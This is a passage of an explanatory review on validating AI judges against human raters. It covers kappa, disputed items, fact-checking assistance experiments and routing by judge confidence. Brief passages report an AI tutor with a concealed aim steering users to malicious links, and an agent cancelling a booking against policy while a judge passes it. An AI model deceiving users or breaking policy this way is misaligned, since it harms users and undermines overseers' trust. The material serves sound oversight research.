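# When human raters and AI judges disagree: using the disputed items to check AI oversight

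## Human raters, AI judges and the items they dispute

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that grades or labels the output of an AI model. It reads an answer, a summary or the record of a finished task and returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two versions. People used to do this grading and still do some of it, partly to find out whether the AI judge deserves trust. When a person (a human rater) and an AI judge grade the same items without seeing each other's labels, they will differ on some of them, called the disputed items. Researchers disagree about whether to study these items as a group or use the same human effort in some other way.

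### Where the grading happens

Reinforcement learning uses scores as rewards, pushing a model towards responses that score well. In mathematics or coding, a program can often compute the score from a known solution. Open-ended tasks have no such solution, so developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one score (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). This costs very little. In the *Autorubric* (2026) training run, which used 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

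Evaluation measures what a model can do, and here AI judges have overtaken people within three years. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, went through 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023 fewer than 1% of the papers used an AI judge; in 2025 the share was 46%. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared an AI judge with human evaluation. (Language models extracted these figures too, though the researchers checked a sample by hand.)

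Operators monitoring a service in daily use have no answer key, so they have an AI judge read the transcripts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this approach on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations that did have an answer key. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the answer key only 56.2% of the time. It passed one conversation that ended politely even though the agent had cancelled an airline booking against the airline's policy. Two human annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this sort. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it was given the policy, and a stronger judge without the policy passed six.

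Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give speed, scale and cost as reasons to use AI judges, and add that a model does not tire or misread the guidelines as people do. They also cite research in which AI judges amplified biases and performed poorly on specialist material. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's guidance that AI judges can also favour longer answers, change their verdict when two options swap places, and score related models too highly. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), an AI judge may replace people where the quality being judged is well defined and errors matter little, but the expert's rating remains the standard in safety assessment and mental health.

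Scalable oversight is the wider research problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. AI judges are one answer, but people then have the smaller, still awkward job of supervising the judges.

### How people validate an AI judge

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate an AI judge. Evaluators have several people rate each item in a set, merge the ratings into a single "gold" label, for instance by majority vote, and count how often the AI judge gives the same label. The gold label is a reference label, meaning the label an evaluator treats as correct when computing accuracy. A reference label may come from ordinary raters, experts or a careful second review, and it is only as reliable as its source. Guerdan and colleagues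 object that some items have more than one reasonable rating, and that merging the ratings for these items loses information about how human opinion was divided.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether an AI judge's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen human annotator, allowing for the money and time the judge saves. The test compares the judge with individual annotators, and needs at least three of them and 50 to 100 examples.

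All of this depends on humans labelling the items independently of the judge. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) places an AI agent in a simulated office for a working day, and an AI judge then rules on a list of checks, such as whether the agent kept a confidence. Human reviewers who could not see the judge's verdicts agreed with 93.1% of them. Agreement rose to 96.3% once the reviewers had seen the verdicts, so nearly half of the disputes disappeared even though the judge had not changed.

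### A table for 1,000 items

Suppose that a human rater and an AI judge each grade the same 1,000 outputs as pass or fail, with these invented results:

| | AI judge passes | AI judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Human fails | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The two give the same label on 700 + 140 = 840 items, so raw agreement is 84%. The remaining 160 items are disputed.

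Raw agreement flatters the judge, because two raters who pass most things will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that the two raters label the same way, and p_e is the share they would match on by luck alone, given how often each rater passes an item. In the table, both raters pass 78% of the items. If each had chosen which items to pass at random, both would have passed 0.78 × 0.78 = 60.8% of the items and both would have failed 0.22 × 0.22 = 4.8%, which makes p_e about 0.657. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657), or about 0.53.

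Chance alone would have produced about 343 disputed items, but the table has 160. The difference of 183 is 53% of the disputes expected by chance, so kappa is 0.53. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly everything passes. In one validation sample in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the AI judge labelled all 105 responses faithful. It matched the human label on 102 of them but missed all three inaccuracies the human had found, so kappa works out at zero. The correction is smaller where passes and fails are more even. In CoworkerBench, the reviewer and judge agreed blind on only 82.0% of whole workdays, less than in the invented table, yet kappa was 0.64. Each passed just under half of the workdays, so chance would have produced only about 50% agreement.

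Comparing raw agreement with kappa needs some care. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa, and the best judge scored 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently does not. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is designated as the better one, the same judge scored 96% and 0.90.

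### What the table leaves open

Neither figure measures correctness. For that, the table needs a third label on each item, the reference label. In a two-way choice with one right answer, a disputed item must have exactly one side right, since the two labels exhaust the possibilities. On an agreed item both sides are right or both are wrong. (With a five-point scale both can also be wrong on a disputed item.)

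Very different sets of true labels could therefore produce the same 1,000-item table. The middle column below assumes that all 840 agreed labels are correct, and the last column assumes that 40 of them are wrong.

| Who is right on the 160 disputed items | Accuracy with no wrong agreed labels | Accuracy with 40 wrong agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The human on all of them | Human 100%, judge 84% | Human 96%, judge 80% |
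| Each on 80 | Human 92%, judge 92% | Human 88%, judge 88% |
| The judge on all of them | Human 84%, judge 100% | Human 80%, judge 96% |

Raw agreement is 84% and kappa 0.53 in all six cases. The disputed items determine which rater is more accurate and by how much, but how accurate either one is also depends on the agreed items. A reviewer who checks only the disputed items can therefore rank the human and the judge but cannot detect their shared errors, which are the agreed items that both got wrong.

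The even split between the two disputed cells makes the overall pass rates equal, at 78%, but it does not mean that each side is right half the time. In CoworkerBench's blind readings of whole workdays, the split was also nearly even, with 9.5% passed only by the judge and 8.5% only by the reviewer. The reviewers then discussed their differences, and on 150 workdays the two assigned to each came to agree on every check. The judge's verdict differed from theirs on eight of the 150, and in all eight the judge had passed what they failed. The reviewers had seen the judge's rulings by then, but Barres and colleagues point out that this could only have drawn them towards the judge.

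Using human consensus as the reference label is a choice, and some researchers don't make it. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of a civic AI tool for disputes over data centres, one of two AI judges flagged 18 claims that the other had accepted. Both human raters had accepted 15 of the 18. Eleven of those 15 raised the same issue of scope, repeated across test conditions, so there were far fewer separate questions than disputed claims. The study reports both judges' results alongside the human labels and treats neither judge as definitive.

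### Three disagreements that look alike

"The raters disagreed" can mean that a human disagreed with an AI judge, that two humans disagreed, or that two AI judges disagreed. Here, an item is disputed only if a human and an AI judge label it differently. An item that people label differently from one another is contested, and it may also be disputed, depending on which person's label is compared with the judge's.

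In CoworkerBench, a reviewer and the AI judge agreed on 93.1% of individual checks (κ 0.71), two reviewers on 90.4% (κ 0.61), and two AI judges from different companies on 96.6% (κ 0.89). Because two reviewers disagreed with each other on nearly 10% of checks, the judge's 7% disagreement with a reviewer doesn't by itself suggest a fault in the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI responses for undesirable behaviour, people instead agreed with each other more often (88.9% of comparisons) than with the judge (86.7%), though the figure for agreement between people is based on just 90 comparisons.

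Merging several people's ratings into one label hides which items they disputed. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined 400 descriptions of software changes that six people had each rated from 0 to 4. For nearly half of the descriptions, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. An AI judge whose rating differs from the median on such an item may still match several of the people who rated it.

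Disagreement between AI judges is the easiest kind to observe, but the evidence for using it as a stand-in for disagreement with people is mixed at best. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which grades papers written by AI research agents, two judges agreed on 82.3% of rulings (κ 0.51), although each was highly consistent with itself. One was more lenient, and passed 12 of 30 submissions on a group of criteria where the other passed six. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Google's Gemini reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus but only 0.51 with Kimi, so when those two judges disagreed, Gemini would often have agreed with the people. Disagreement between judges also misses the cases where they make the same mistake.

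How often the reviewer and the judge disagree also depends on how much each item covers. On CoworkerBench, they disagreed on about 7% of single checks but 18% of whole workdays, since one disputed check is often enough to change the verdict for the whole day.

### Paying for the label first

A dispute cannot be identified until a person has labelled the item. Finding the 160 disputed items in the table takes 1,000 human labels, a little over six for each dispute. At the 7% dispute rate in CoworkerBench's checks, each dispute takes about 14 labels. The AI judge saves no human work on the items people label, so the disputes are useful only for what they reveal about the items that only the judge will grade. The alternative is to guess in advance where a person's label would matter, using signals that are available earlier, such as the judge's stated confidence.

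Five views have formed around this problem:

1. Study disputed items separately, because the disputes in a labelled sample show where human and AI grading part ways and which kinds of item need a careful second review.

2. Route by the AI judge's confidence, so that its label stands where it is sure and a person rates the rest, a decision that requires no human label beforehand.

3. Choose items by what a human label would teach, which means spending each label where it would most reduce the judge's ignorance, whether or not a dispute is likely there.

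4. Sample at random, because picking items by disagreement can distort the comparison by itself: He and colleagues found that it can make even an ordinary human rater appear to outperform the others.

5. Keep the disagreement as information about people, because on some questions raters divide for good reasons and a single verdict would erase the division.

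## The case for studying disputed items separately

An AI judge can be too lenient with some answers and too strict with others, yet pass the same share of them as a careful person would. These errors cancel out in an average over the whole set, but they can still be found among the disputed items, which is the main reason to study those items as a group.

### How opposite errors cancel

The judge passes some items that the human also passes, and some that the human fails. The same is true of the human. Subtracting one pass rate from the other removes the items that both pass, which leaves:

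judge pass rate − human pass rate = share only the judge passes − share only the human passes

In the table of 1,000 items, this difference is 8% − 8% = 0. The share of disputed items is the sum of the same two numbers, 16%, which can't be worked out from the difference alone. Collecting more items doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the difference more precise. On CoworkerBench's whole workdays, the disputes nearly cancelled, leaving the two pass rates one point apart.

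If a developer wants only the overall pass rate, wrong passes and wrong fails that cancel out do no harm. They matter when each label has its own consequences. In training, a wrong pass rewards a bad answer, and a wrong fail on another answer doesn't undo that.

A judge's bias can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose that half of the 1,000 outputs are long answers from one model, half are short answers from another, and the judge favours long answers. The human passes 390 of each, so the models tie at 78%. The judge passes the same 390 long answers and 80 more, but only 310 of the short ones. It scores the first model at 94% and the second at 62%, while its overall pass rate is still 78%, the same as the human's. Breaking down the results by model would expose the problem, but the developer would have to think of doing so. Reading the 160 disputed items would suggest the cause,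 since every answer passed only by the judge would be long and every answer passed only by the human would be short.

Human raters and an AI judge can also be about equally accurate overall despite their disagreements, when each side is right on about half of the disputes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something close to this when they compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions from nine sources. One source, Hidden Agenda, consists of conversations between a user and an AI tutor. In some of them the tutor has a concealed aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link, and the task is to say whether the tutor is behaving suspiciously.

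The human majority was right on 83.3% of 60 test conversations and the model on 81.7%, a difference of one conversation. Yet the two almost never erred on the same ones. People noticed when the tutor steered the talk towards a researcher's email address, which the model missed. The model noticed suspicious links presented as educational resources, which people missed. The two accuracies suggest that either could do the job alone, while the disputed conversations suggest using both. (The pattern rests on few cases, as the model was wrong on only 15 of the full 100 conversations.)

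### When raters see the AI's verdict

The same arithmetic applies when the AI helps a human rater. Suppose that a rater gives a pass or fail, then sees the AI's verdict and may change the label. If the two already agree, the verdict gives the rater no reason to change. On a disputed item, switching to the AI's verdict corrects an error if the AI is right and spoils a correct label if it is wrong. So:

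change in accuracy = (share disputed with the AI right × how often the rater switches there) − (share disputed with the AI wrong × how often the rater switches there)

Take the 160 disputed items again, assume that all 840 agreed labels are correct, and let the rater switch on 60% of disputes whether or not the AI is right. The result depends entirely on the mix:

| AI right on | Errors corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Rater's accuracy |
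|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 160 disputes | 66 | 30 | 89.0% → 92.6% |
| 80 of 160 disputes | 48 | 48 | 92.0% → 92.0% |
| 50 of 160 disputes | 30 | 66 | 95.0% → 91.4% |

In the middle row, the rater changes 96 labels and accuracy stays the same. A rater who could partly tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones would do better. If this rater changed the label in 60% of the disputes where the AI was right but only 30% of those where it was wrong, accuracy in the middle row would be 94.4%.

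In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described how easily a researcher could miss that assistance can hurt raters when the model is wrong. An experiment could show that assistance raises raters' accuracy overall, even though they did worse on the cases the model got wrong than they would have done alone. The researcher would see this after separating those cases from the ones the model got right.

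In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave law students an assistant that checks debt-collection cases against legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on. In a controlled study with 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. That overall gain in accuracy is worth having, but it could come from many corrections and a few spoiled judgements, or from a great many of both, and the difference would matter to a court. Worledge and colleagues also analysed over-reliance, because they regard automation bias, the tendency to accept AI recommendations blindly, as most damaging when it overturns an answer the person would have got right.

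### Nine ways of helping a fact-checker

A year later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported results of the kind Bridgers had described. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to judge whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences, each with a reference label from three raters trained in fact-checking. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

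The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which that confidence was 62% or lower, the ones that a routing rule would hand to people. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 participants, rated the sentences. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work:

- search results alone, or search results with the chosen quotations (the "evidence");
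- various combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence;
- a "debate", which set a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate".

These are the results for three of the ten groups:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
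| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so the overall gain in the last column was only 2.5 points and was not statistically significant.

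With effects of that size, help and harm would cancel out if the AI were right on about 53% of the items. If it were right on 90%, the same display would seem to add nearly 12 points, and the harm would not show in the average. The real gain on such items would probably be smaller, because raters make fewer mistakes on easy sentences and so have less to correct.

These accuracies can be restated in terms of disputes because each final label was either "accurate" or "inaccurate". Without help, raters contradicted a correct AI verdict in about 17% of all ratings and a wrong one in about 24%. When raters saw the verdict with its reasoning, they made about half as many errors where the AI was right, but gave about a quarter fewer correct labels where it was wrong. The AI therefore persuaded raters more often when it was right, so they were not following it blindly. Their accuracy improved little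 because the AI was wrong in most of the disputes over these sentences.

The experiment's best-supported result is that showing reasoning with a verdict did harm (p < 0.001), even though the display warned raters in several places that the AI could mislead them. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also did significant harm where the AI was wrong, but showing a verdict alone did not. The debate and the plain search results made no detectable difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored them.

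Offering a bonus for reaching 80% accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. The bonus did help people working alone on those sentences, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But their accuracy across all sentences rose by only 1.6 points, which was not significant, so the overall average would have hidden this effect too.

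Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that raised accuracy where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. This benefit is less certain than the harm from verdicts, because its overall p-value was 0.023 and a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unaided group would require about 0.006. Jain and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict may rest on good evidence, so this group may have seen good evidence even where the AI was wrong.

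The benefit disappeared in a later wave, when the same pool of raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything (evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence) reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The formula predicts this if the switching rates stay the same, because better raters leave fewer errors for the AI to correct and have more correct labels to lose. A finding about assistance therefore holds only for raters of similar skill.

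### Two suggestions instead of a verdict

Xu and colleagues tested a gentler form of help. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Three people answered each of 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of these questions and wrong on 76.

Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%, a significant gain of 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain of 5.3 points that was not significant. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the 38% of questions that the model got right. Xu and colleagues also found that participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

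They read this as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study. Where the model was wrong, accuracy did not rise significantly, but it did not fall either. The confidence intervals for the two gains also overlap (5.8 to 29.0 points, and −2.2 to 12.7), so the gains may differ by less than they seem to. A second suggestion also gives people a chance to be right when the model's main answer is wrong, which presumably explains why participants who adopted a suggestion in those cases were still right 22% of the time.

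The losses are visible in individual questions. The test set was drawn from 191 low-confidence questions. On 24 of these, most unaided people answered incorrectly, while most assisted participants accepted a correct suggestion. On 15 others, most unaided people answered correctly, but most assisted participants followed a wrong suggestion.

The gains and losses involved different kinds of question. Ten of the 24 gains came from reading-comprehension questions on long texts, where a suggestion told people what to look for. Eight of the 15 losses came from factual questions that required web searches. Xu and colleagues think that on tedious questions people used suggestions, even wrong ones, as a shortcut instead of working carefully. A developer could show suggestions for the long texts and withhold them for the searches, although it would be wise to test this rule first because it is based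 on so few questions.

AI explanations do not always make people worse at catching errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people given a language model's explanations agreed most with correct predictions and recovered best from wrong ones. In another, adding an explanation to a prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. The paper recommends reporting people's responses to right and wrong AI outputs separately, which is easier to defend than any general rule about explanations.

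### How far a dispute can stand in for a reference label

These experiments sorted items by whether the AI was right, not by whether the human and the AI disagreed. Sorting by correctness requires a reference label on every item. Jain and colleagues got these labels from trained fact-checkers, and Xu and colleagues got them from answer keys. Someone checking an AI judge in ordinary use typically has neither.

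Separating disputed items from the rest only requires the rater to label each item before seeing the AI's verdict. The split shows which labels the verdict could change and, if the rater then answers again, how often it did. The number of changed labels limits how much the verdict could have affected accuracy. In the worked example, the rater switched 96 of 1,000 labels, so accuracy can't have risen or fallen by more than 9.6 percentage points. Finding the actual change within that range requires reference labels.

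Separating the disputed items can reduce the number of reference labels needed. If the verdict changes labels only on disputed items, carefully reviewing those 160 is enough to rank the human and the judge and to calculate the verdict's net effect exactly, so the other 840 need no review. This is probably the best practical argument for treating disputed items as a group, and it holds even if the disputes have nothing in common.

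The shortcut fails when assistance changes labels on agreed items. Among the 280 sentences, unaided raters made the same mistake as the AI in about 15% of ratings. Good evidence might correct some of these shared errors even when the AI's verdict was wrong, and a review confined to disputes would miss those corrections. The design of the fact-checking experiment also ruled out the shortcut, because each group saw only one display and the assisted raters never gave an unaided label.

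Some gains and losses that cancel out in overall accuracy can also be found without looking at disputed items. In a third condition, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks and asked people to help with the ones it was unsure of. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3%, but accuracy on the search questions rose from 31.7% to 49.2%, and accuracy on all three sets of questions about deception fell to zero. On the deception questions, the model had divided the topic of the conversation into subtasks and left out the question itself. For example, it turned a conversation in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link into ten subtasks about gardening. A breakdown by question type reveals this and requires no extra data, so it makes sense to try the obvious breakdowns first.

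Which items count as disputed depends on which humans rate them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used a set of summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had scored. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. A developer who reviewed the items on which the judge's scores differed from the crowdworkers' would therefore learn mostly about the crowdworkers.

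Selecting items by disagreement can distort comparisons between raters, but so can pooling all the items. As He and colleagues found, the usual comparison with a merged label often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people when human raters disagree among themselves.

### Disputes that reveal taste

The disputes discussed so far all had a right answer, but many disputes do not. In those cases, the disputed items can show what human raters and AI judges each value. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where people submit a data set and a question, receive a full analysis from each of two AI models, and vote for the better one without knowing which model wrote which. Three AI judges then voted on 500 of these pairs and agreed with the human vote on 66.2%, 66.6% and 67.2% of them.

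An average vote would say nothing here. The site puts the two reports in random order, so people and judges should each choose the first report about half the time however much they disagree. Sun and colleagues instead compared the features of the reports that each side chose:

| Report chosen | By people | By AI judges (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The one with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
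| The one whose model made more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| The one with more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

A tool call is a step in which the model runs code or uses another program, so the number of tool calls roughly measures the model's unseen work. The judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support in their written reasons.

The 13-point gap for figures is a difference between two shares, so the identity gives an estimate of how the disputed pairs split. About a third of all pairs were disputed. If the same is true of pairs with unequal numbers of figures, the person chose the more illustrated report in about 70% of the disputes and the judge chose it in the rest. A liking for charts therefore explains part of the disagreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

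In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges did so in 67.6% to 78.4%. In one pair of reports analysing survival data, the user preferred the report with the stronger charts, while all three judges preferred the other. Two judges explained that the report they chose correctly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

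The AI judges decided which report was more correct, and no independent statistician checked their decision, so we can't conclude that people chose looks over truth. If a user overlooks a statistical mistake because the charts are good, that is an error rather than a preference, and we can't tell from the votes which of the two occurred.

The disputes were large enough to affect the rankings. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 competing models by the human votes and again by each judge's votes on the same 500 pairs. The judges' rankings had correlations of only 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the difference is noise, because each model appeared only about 83 times in the 500 pairs. Each pair also had only one human vote, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

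*JudgeProfile* (2026) offers a way to test whether a dispute is about taste. It asks raters to pick an overall winner and a winner on each of several attributes, such as harmfulness or factual accuracy. On pairs chosen because AI judges disagreed about them, 21 judges agreed on the overall winner 49.8% of the time and on single attributes 84.3% of the time. Seven people who rated 21 pairs chosen in the same way agreed 57.6% of the time on the overall winner and 92.8% on single attributes. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how raters weigh the attributes, since they mostly agree on which response wins each one.

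But the 84.3% average combines very different rates of agreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. The last two are questions of fact, so a developer who attributed all such disputes to taste would miss real errors.

### A fair correlation and poor choices

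Correlation, the usual summary when judges give scores, can mislead in a related way. In best-of-n selection, a common use of AI judges, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the judge picks one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept.

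To see how good the choices were, Landesberg measured the share of the possible gain that the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

The result was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when blind guessing would manage about 25%.

Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that gives high scores on the easy prompts and low scores on the hard ones will correlate fairly well with the reference scores, even if it cannot tell which of four answers to the same prompt is best. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. With those differences removed, the correlation fell to 0.27. Adding an answer that a model had been told to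 make bad raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges all had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The drop was not always serious, since GPT-5.2 still achieved 69.4% of the possible gain even though its correlation fell from 0.87 overall to 0.70 within prompts.

Landesberg used the reference scores that came with the data set and collected no new human votes, so the study is evidence about averaging more than about disputes between a particular person and a judge. It still bears on how to define a dispute. If the judge is used to choose between answers to one prompt, the item to compare is a pair of those answers, and a disagreement about one answer's score is irrelevant.

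Ties then become a problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On pairs where neither the judge nor the reference scores produced a tie, the two agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting each of the judge's ties as a coin toss lowers agreement to 55.2%.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly nearly eliminated ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, some of them deliberately easy. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, direct comparison had lower recovery than scoring, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5. Anyone collecting disputed items from a judge that gives scores must decide how to handle ties, because leaving them out would drop most of the pairs on which this judge was unhelpful.

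## The case for routing by the AI judge's confidence

The AI judge's confidence is available before people rate the items, whereas disputes are known only afterwards, too late to reduce the rating work. If the judge makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low, a developer can accept its confident labels and pay people to rate only the rest.

Machine-learning researchers have long studied this kind of routing as selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, and as learning to defer, where a system hands an item to a person when the person seems more likely to be right.

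The effect on accuracy is simple to calculate:

change in accuracy = share of items routed to people × (people's accuracy on those items − judge's accuracy on those items)

People can be worse than the judge overall and still improve the result, provided they are better on the items they receive.

### How to set a threshold

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Run the judge many times on each item, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
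2. Take the most common label as its verdict.
3. Take the share of runs that gave this label as its confidence. If 45 of 50 runs pass an answer, the verdict is a pass with 90% confidence.
4. On a sample that has both human labels and reference labels, try different thresholds and keep the one with the best combined accuracy.
5. On new items, accept the verdict if its confidence is above the threshold, and send the item to people if it isn't.

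The sample in step 4 should be separate from the items used to report the result, because when many thresholds are tried on one set of items, the one that performs best does so partly by luck.

A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence, or read off the probability that the model assigns to its label. Either number must be calibrated, so that 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are right. It must also discriminate, so that correct labels tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Xu and colleagues point out that confidence can have one of these properties without the other. A judge that is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing.

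### A gain on factual sentences

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues began with a routing experiment. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Working without help, 475 people also rated the sentences, with about 5.5 ratings for each, and the majority label was right on 80.6%. Those totals alone give no reason to replace any of the AI's labels with a human one.

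On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed, with the human majority right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using human labels there and AI labels everywhere else gave 89.3% accuracy, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone (p = 0.012). That is about 30 more correct labels, and people would have to rate only one sentence in seven. Routing worked because human accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI's confidence dropped.

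The true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which they call a key limitation, and the p-value is not adjusted for that choice. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. The confidence scores were also noisy. On average, only about 33 of the 50 runs per sentence were valid, so a sentence with a long-run share of 62% could easily score anywhere from 54% to 70%.

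Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters saw the AI's search results and quotations. The majority label on the 280 sentences was then right 84.5% of the time. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, practised raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, about halfway between the two earlier figures. (The number of ratings per sentence differed between rounds, so the comparison is rough.)

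### Almost no gain on a wider set of tasks

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much more varied set of 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, web research, long texts, reasoning puzzles and deception. They dropped one source because GPT-5-mini was already right on 98.3% of it, which left 1,586 items. They used 634 of these to adjust the model's stated confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the result on the other 952.

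The best routing rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The 0.4-point gain amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search (web-research questions) and one from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The rules kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of the items.

The results on low-confidence items explain much of the difference between the two studies:

| | Factual sentences | Mixed tasks |
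|---|---|---|
| AI, all test items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all test items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Combined by routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |

(The last two figures for the mixed tasks come from 122 test items. They were drawn from the lowest-confidence tenth of each source, or fifth in one case, and are not exactly the items that the rules routed.)

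People did better than the AI on the factual sentences where its confidence was low. On the mixed tasks, the low-confidence items were hard for people and the AI alike, so handing them all to people would have gained nothing.

The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual routing rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. Among the 122 low-confidence items alone, always choosing the side that was right would have raised accuracy from 37.7% to 53.3%.

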